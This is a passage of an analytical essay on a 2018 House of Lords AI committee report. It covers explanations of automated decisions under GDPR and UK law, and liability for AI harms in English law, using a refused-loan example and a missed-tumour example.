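If Parliament had made paragraph 105 law, it would have applied to every sector and come close to the blanket regulation that the committee advised against. Without a law, it mostly relied on companies choosing to follow it. Existing regulators could perhaps have applied it in their own fields, but not in fields such as recruitment, where no regulator was responsible for checking the software. Paragraph 99 fits the committee's wider approach better because it leaves the choice to regulators who know the field, although any regulator without the necessary power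 would have needed legislation to get it.

### A refused loan

Suppose a plumber applies online for an £8,000 loan to replace her van. The bank's neural network scores her below the cut-off, and the bank refuses the loan within seconds, without any employee seeing her application.

Losing the van could cost her much of her income, so the committee's rule probably applies. The bank might offer her a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. It might say, for example, that the network would have approved the loan if she had owed £1,500 less on her credit cards. She can act on that, and it might satisfy her, but it is not a full explanation. Many other changes might also have changed the result, and the bank chooses which one to mention. If a different postcode would have got her the loan, she may never find out.

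Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, also covered this refusal. It gave people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. One exception allowed automated decisions that were necessary for a contract, but a bank relying on it still had to let the customer obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists the automatic refusal of online credit among the significant effects.

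If an employee had to sign off the same refusal, but only looked at the score before clicking "refuse", the committee's rule would still apply, because it depends on how the system could affect the plumber's life. The bank could argue that Article 22 did not apply, because a person had made the decision.

The ICO's draft would reject that argument. Under its criteria, the employee must consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result before the bank applies it. He must do this for every applicant, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If he does review the file properly, the refusal falls outside the special rules on automated decisions, even though the network's score may have been what persuaded him. (An opaque network makes this harder for the bank to claim, since an employee can hardly understand the logic of a system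 that nobody can explain to him.)

Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, criticised this limit in his evidence to the committee. He said that few highly significant decisions are fully automated and that software often supports a person's judgement, for example in detecting child abuse. He added that few fully automated decisions are significant individually, though they might be over time. He wanted the law to cover decisions in which AI plays only a part, as France's Digital Republic Act 2016 does for public bodies. The committee shared his concern, and the greatest strength of paragraph 105 is probably that it has no exemption for systems that merely advise a person.

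### Whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation

The committee described Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people a right to ask how an automated decision was reached. Scholars disagreed about whether the regulation contained this right. Its clearest reference to an explanation of a particular decision is in Recital 71, in the preamble, which is not legally binding. Sceptics argued that people could demand only limited information about how a system works in general.

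Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, accepted that no single provision has that name but denied that the right was illusory. They relied on Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The ICO's *Legal framework* similarly finds the right implicit in Articles 15 and 22, because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

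The committee thought the UK's Data Protection Bill went further towards a right to an explanation, and quoted Sandra Wachter, an expert on the subject, who called two of its provisions excellent. One was a duty to tell people about the outcome and the other was a right to ask for reconsideration or for a decision not made by an algorithm, but neither entitled people to the reasons for a refusal.

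In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. British courts did not have to follow the ruling because Britain had already left the EU.

### The government's reply

The UK government responded in four paragraphs to the committee's three recommendations on intelligibility. It agreed that algorithmic transparency was important but warned that overemphasising it could deter AI development, and that transparency could be prohibitively difficult to achieve for deep learning.

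Most of the reply was about health. Many of the most important medical uses, including diagnostics, would rely on deep learning, and the government feared that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients an important part of their care. The health department thought the recommendation too broad and likely to interfere with work already under way. It preferred techniques that reduce or bypass the black box problem, such as counterfactuals and explanations of how much weight an algorithm gives to each input.

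The medical objection is serious, but the government did not argue separately about lending or recruitment. The health department's position was also closer to the committee's than its tone suggests, because a counterfactual is a kind of explanation. They disagreed mainly about how complete an explanation had to be. In its reply, the government did not say whether regulators would get the powers described in paragraph 99 or whether the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would write the guidance.

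### Guidance without the force of law

The guidance originated in the 2017 Hall-Pesenti Review, which recommended that the ICO and the Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions, and the government gave them the job in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*. They published the guidance in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*). The guidance is not a statutory code.

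The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022), a later version, partly answers Veale's criticism. It argues that organisations using personal data should explain AI-assisted decisions even when a person is meaningfully involved, because the general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability still apply. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* identifies six main types of explanation and distinguishes information about how an organisation governs its system from information about what happened in a particular case.

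The ICO's standard is lower than the committee's. Organisations may use black box models if they have considered the risks and if additional tools make the results explainable enough for the field. They should admit that these tools do not fully explain the results. But the ICO is fairly strict about loans, where it says the standards for justifying decisions largely require fully transparent systems. Its research found that some banks and insurers use opaque models for comparison and insight but keep interpretable ones for decisions about customers. The plumber's bank would go against both the guidance and those firms' practice.

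Public bodies have a separate scheme for publishing records of the algorithmic tools they use. The CDEI helped develop the standard for these records. The government first published the standard in November 2021 and said in February 2024 that it would become compulsory for government departments. A record describes a tool's purpose and its role in decisions. People can learn from a record that a system exists, but not why the system counted against them.

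### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so a bank can no longer easily avoid the special rules with a token signature. This is an improvement, but Veale wanted the rules to cover every decision that AI influences, and they still do not.

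In other respects the Act is more permissive. A bank can generally let a network make significant decisions alone, though the restrictions are tighter when sensitive information such as health data is involved. The bank must tell customers about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. The committee wanted developers to prove that a system could explain its decisions before anyone used it, whereas the Act leaves the plumber to challenge the refusal afterwards.

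The four safeguards do not expressly include an explanation. "Information about decisions" could mean the reasons, or little more than notice of the result. Ministers can add safeguards through regulations, with Parliament's approval, so they could require explanations without another Act. They can also specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could strengthen or weaken the protection. Police forces can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement.

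The ICO put *Explaining decisions made with AI* under review after the Act became law. *AdTech 3.0*, which the ICO published on 13 November 2026, described the ICO's code of practice on AI and automated decisions as still forthcoming.

### How far networks can be explained in 2026

Anthropic has trained its Claude models to translate some of their internal activity into readable text. The company says its methods make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, but detecting these is a different task from telling borrowers why they were refused a loan.

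## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm

An explanation may help a patient or a borrower understand what went wrong, but it does not compensate them for the harm. Paragraphs 304 to 318 of the 2018 report cover legal liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm, including the duty to compensate the person harmed. The committee had in mind decisions about mortgages, medical diagnoses and the movements of automated vehicles.

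Several witnesses saw uncertainty about liability as an obstacle to using AI. The Royal College of Radiologists told the committee that people often call it a major hurdle to widespread adoption. Mike Lynch said nobody would get far with these systems until insurance and liability were sorted out. The committee agreed. The college's January 2026 position paper, *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*, still reports members' "unease around medical liability".

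### Negligence and strict product liability

English law offers two main routes to compensation for someone who has no contract with the people responsible. The first is negligence, which depends on fault. The claimant has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. A professional must act as a reasonable body of the profession would.
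3. **Causation.** The harm would probably not have happened but for the breach.
4. **Foreseeability.** The harm was a reasonably foreseeable result.

The second route is strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, where the claimant does not have to prove fault, only that a product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and that this defect caused an injury or certain kinds of property damage. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, a page on its current review, the Act was meant to give consumers a simpler claim where they know far less than the maker about how a product works.

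Both routes are easiest to follow when the product that caused the harm is the same as the one the maker tested and sold. A system that learns after release may have changed since then. Its developer can test the January version thoroughly and still not know how the June version will behave, and by December no copy of the June version may be left to examine.

### A missed tumour

Suppose an NHS trust buys software that marks suspicious areas on chest scans. The software retrains itself every month on new scans from a data supplier. After the April update, it gets worse at spotting small tumours near the heart. In May it fails to mark a tumour in a patient's lung, the radiologist also misses it, and doctors find the cancer a year later.

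The trust is the obvious defendant because a hospital owes its patients a duty of care, but breach is harder to prove. The teacher would have to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of the profession, or that the trust chose or monitored the software carelessly. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission considers a similar system and thinks it might be difficult to prove negligence against a healthcare provider that used the tool as intended and otherwise acted reasonably.

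She may have a way round this. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers unintended harm. It treats a hospital's duty to its patients as "non-delegable", so the hospital keeps the duty even when someone else does part of the work. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) repeats the drafters' example, in which a trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in a diagnostic tool.

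The trust could then be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would have to seek a contribution from the developer, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. This would help the teacher, but the trust might have to bear the loss under its contract with the developer, a practice that the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised. However, the statement doesn't bind any court, and non-delegable duties exist only in certain relationships, such as those between hospitals and patients or employers and staff.

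The trust could also be liable if it avoided AI. The taskforce thinks a professional may sometimes be negligent for not using a tool that a competent colleague would have used.

The developer's duty is less certain. The taskforce thinks the developer of a specialised tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. A developer is also more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising because it could penalise developers for being careful, but notes that a developer who withholds a safety update risks harming more people and facing more claims.

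If the developer owes a duty of care, the system's learning after release might make breach easier to prove. Letting the system update unchecked looks careless, because a careful developer would test each new version on a fixed set of old scans before letting hospitals use it, and would probably have caught the April problem.

The developer could still argue that nobody foresaw this particular failure. The Law Commission considers that argument using the example of a household robot that passes every safety test and then injures an infant, for reasons nobody can discover. The exact mechanism does not have to be foreseeable, as long as the harm was a foreseeable risk of the activity, even an unlikely one. A missed tumour is an obvious risk of tumour-detection software. But if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, there would be no breach, and the teacher would lose that claim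 even though the harm was foreseeable.

Now suppose the data supplier had labelled some small tumours as healthy tissue. That mistake may explain the whole failure, but the supplier never dealt with the teacher and could not have switched the software off. When courts decide whether a defendant owed a duty, they consider how close it was to the victim and how much control it had over the harm. The supplier had a lot of influence despite being remote from the teacher, and the trust, which was close to her, had little say in the design. The Law Commission says the duties of each business in such a chain are currently unclear.

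Then she has to prove causation. If the developer kept the March version, an expert can run her scan through both versions and compare the results, which is what Chris Reed called ex post transparency. That comparison is impossible if the developer overwrote the March version. The taskforce thinks judges could draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records. Judges might also extend the approach in *Fairchild* (2002), an asbestos case in which it was enough that the defendant had materially increased the risk of injury. She must also show that earlier treatment would probably have helped, as in any claim about a late diagnosis.

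Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the 1987 Act generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product. She may have a claim if the software came built into a scanner, but probably not if the trust used the same software over the internet, even though her injury would be the same. Even with the scanner, she has to show that it was defective, and one missed tumour may not prove that when the system usually finds more tumours than radiologists do. The producer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and the April update introduced this defect.

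Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, makes this point more generally in a paper on American litigation. She argues in the abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), that the usual test for a defect suits products in a static condition, whereas products with AI components show "behavior". Strict liability would also give the teacher little recourse against the trust, which used the system but did not make it, or against the data supplier, whose dataset is not a physical product.

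### Where the witnesses disagreed

The law firm Kemp Little told the Lords committee that liability depends on what behaviour people could reasonably expect and what results they could foresee, and that AI challenges both "in a fundamental way". Karen Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, thought the lack of reasonable foresight would break the chain of causation on which negligence relies. Judging by the robot example, both probably overstated the problem of foreseeability. Their concern about causation was stronger, because a claimant often can't show why an opaque system did what it did.

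Yeung also pointed out that a court can find a solution only after somebody has been harmed. The first victims therefore have to spend time and pay legal fees to find out what the law is.

Reed was less worried. He said the law applies to people and how they use technology, so someone using the algorithm can always bear responsibility. He is right that there will be someone to sue, but he predicted only that the law "will find somebody liable or not liable", which doesn't guarantee the victim compensation. He also conceded that designers in another country might hold the necessary information, making litigation "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". In 2025 the Law Commission similarly warned about the cost of experts and about trade secrets.

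Companies were split too. Mark Taylor of Dyson did not foresee any of its products falling outside existing legislation, because the company complies with the rules wherever it sells. Dyson makes vacuum cleaners, which the 1987 Act plainly covers, so this position is easier for it to take. Complying with safety rules also does not by itself rule out a claim. Paul Clarke of Ocado, the online grocer, did not know whether responsibility would lie with whoever supplied the data, built the AI, validated it or operated it, and expected courts to spend years deciding case by case. Joseph Reger of Fujitsu wanted new definitions of liability "very soon". This is compatible with his earlier statement to the committee that AI needs no regulation, since liability rules let a firm sell first and make it pay if something goes wrong.

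In its 2026 statement, the taskforce mostly agrees with Reed. It expects judges to extend existing principles step by step, as they have for earlier technologies. It is less confident about AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable unless the law develops.

### Could the AI system itself be liable?

An AI system is not a legal person, so unlike a company, it cannot hold rights and duties, make contracts, or sue or be sued. Sarah Morley and David Lawrence of Newcastle University told the committee that unless this changes, the government will have to decide whether developers or owners take responsibility.

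In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider legal status for robots. It also asked for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for accidents involving driverless cars. The Law Commission notes that the idea of legal status has gone no further. Without recommending a change, it says that legal personality could fill gaps in liability, but that developers could also use it to protect themselves.

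Yeung thought the answer should depend on how society wants to distribute losses, which seems the right approach. The teacher gains nothing from suing software that has no money. Somebody would have to fund or insure the software, and a compulsory insurance scheme could do that without making it a legal person.

### What the committee decided

The committee said in paragraph 317 that AI systems might make mistakes that cause harm, particularly when an algorithm "learns and evolves of its own accord". Neither the committee nor its witnesses were clear whether this called for new legal mechanisms. In paragraph 318, the committee asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to consider whether existing legislation was adequate and to recommend remedies where appropriate. It said the Commission should, at the very least, establish clear principles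 for accountability and intelligibility, and should finish the work "as soon as possible".

Referring the question to the Law Commission made sense because experienced lawyers disagreed about a technical part of private law, and the Commission exists to work through such problems. It also made sense to include intelligibility, because a claimant who cannot find out how a system reached its output will struggle to prove causation.

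The committee's call for a Law Commission review was a weak way to get the work done. "The legal liability issues of AI" covers cars, scans and mortgages, which raise quite different questions. The committee suggested no order of priority and no deadline, and named no department to sponsor the review, although the Commission normally needs ministers' agreement before it starts a project. Given what the radiologists had told it, the committee could at least have asked the Commission to start with medical devices.

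The UK government welcomed the recommendation in a single paragraph but did not make the referral. It said that the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council would consider the concerns and "as appropriate, engage the Law Commission". This left the decision to three advisory or co-ordinating bodies, none of which still exists. If the referral turned into a postponement, the government's response is mostly to blame.

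### What the Law Commission has done since

The Law Commission's most complete work on AI began separately. In March 2018, a month before the Lords reported, the government asked it and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on self-driving vehicles. Their final report in 2022 led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving vehicle behaves, and the person in the driving seat is immune from many driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. An earlier Act, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable.

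A similar scheme would suit the teacher well. She could claim from one organisation, and the trust, the developer and the data supplier could argue about the April update without her. But the existing scheme works because drivers must already have insurance, and most users of AI are not required to have it.

In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee repeated the request for a Law Commission review in its report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It was concerned about liability across the whole chain of companies that build and use these models. The Commission published a discussion paper in July 2025, seven years after the original request in paragraph 318. In it, the Commission explains the problems clearly but deliberately makes no proposals. It also warns against assuming that every gap in liability needs filling, since the law already holds no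 one liable for some harms.

The Law Commission's product liability review comes closest to what the Lords wanted, though it seems to have other origins. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory and compliance* traces it to the Commission's 2021 consultation on its programme of work and to separate consultations by the product safety regulator. The Commission published the terms of reference in December 2025. Its consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

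The Commission's provisional proposals would significantly change the teacher's position. "Product" would include AI systems supplied digitally, so it would no longer matter whether the software came inside a scanner. If evidence was exceptionally difficult to obtain, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The time limit that runs from a product's supply, currently ten years, would restart if the producer substantially modified the product. Whether a routine monthly update counts as a substantial modification could matter a lot for systems that keep learning. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products, which could address the argument that the defect arose after supply.

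Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* reports that the EU has already extended strict liability to software and AI through a directive. Member states must implement it by December 2026 for products that reach the market after that. Northern Ireland is also due to adopt those rules by 9 December, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so patients there may soon have a better claim than patients in England.

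Ministers want to build on the review by looking at who should be liable for cyber breaches. In the October 2026 Budget, they promised a consultation on this next year, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026).

The Law Commission's main proposals cover injury, psychiatric harm, property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The mortgage applicant, one of the committee's examples, would get no compensation under them for being wrongly refused a loan.
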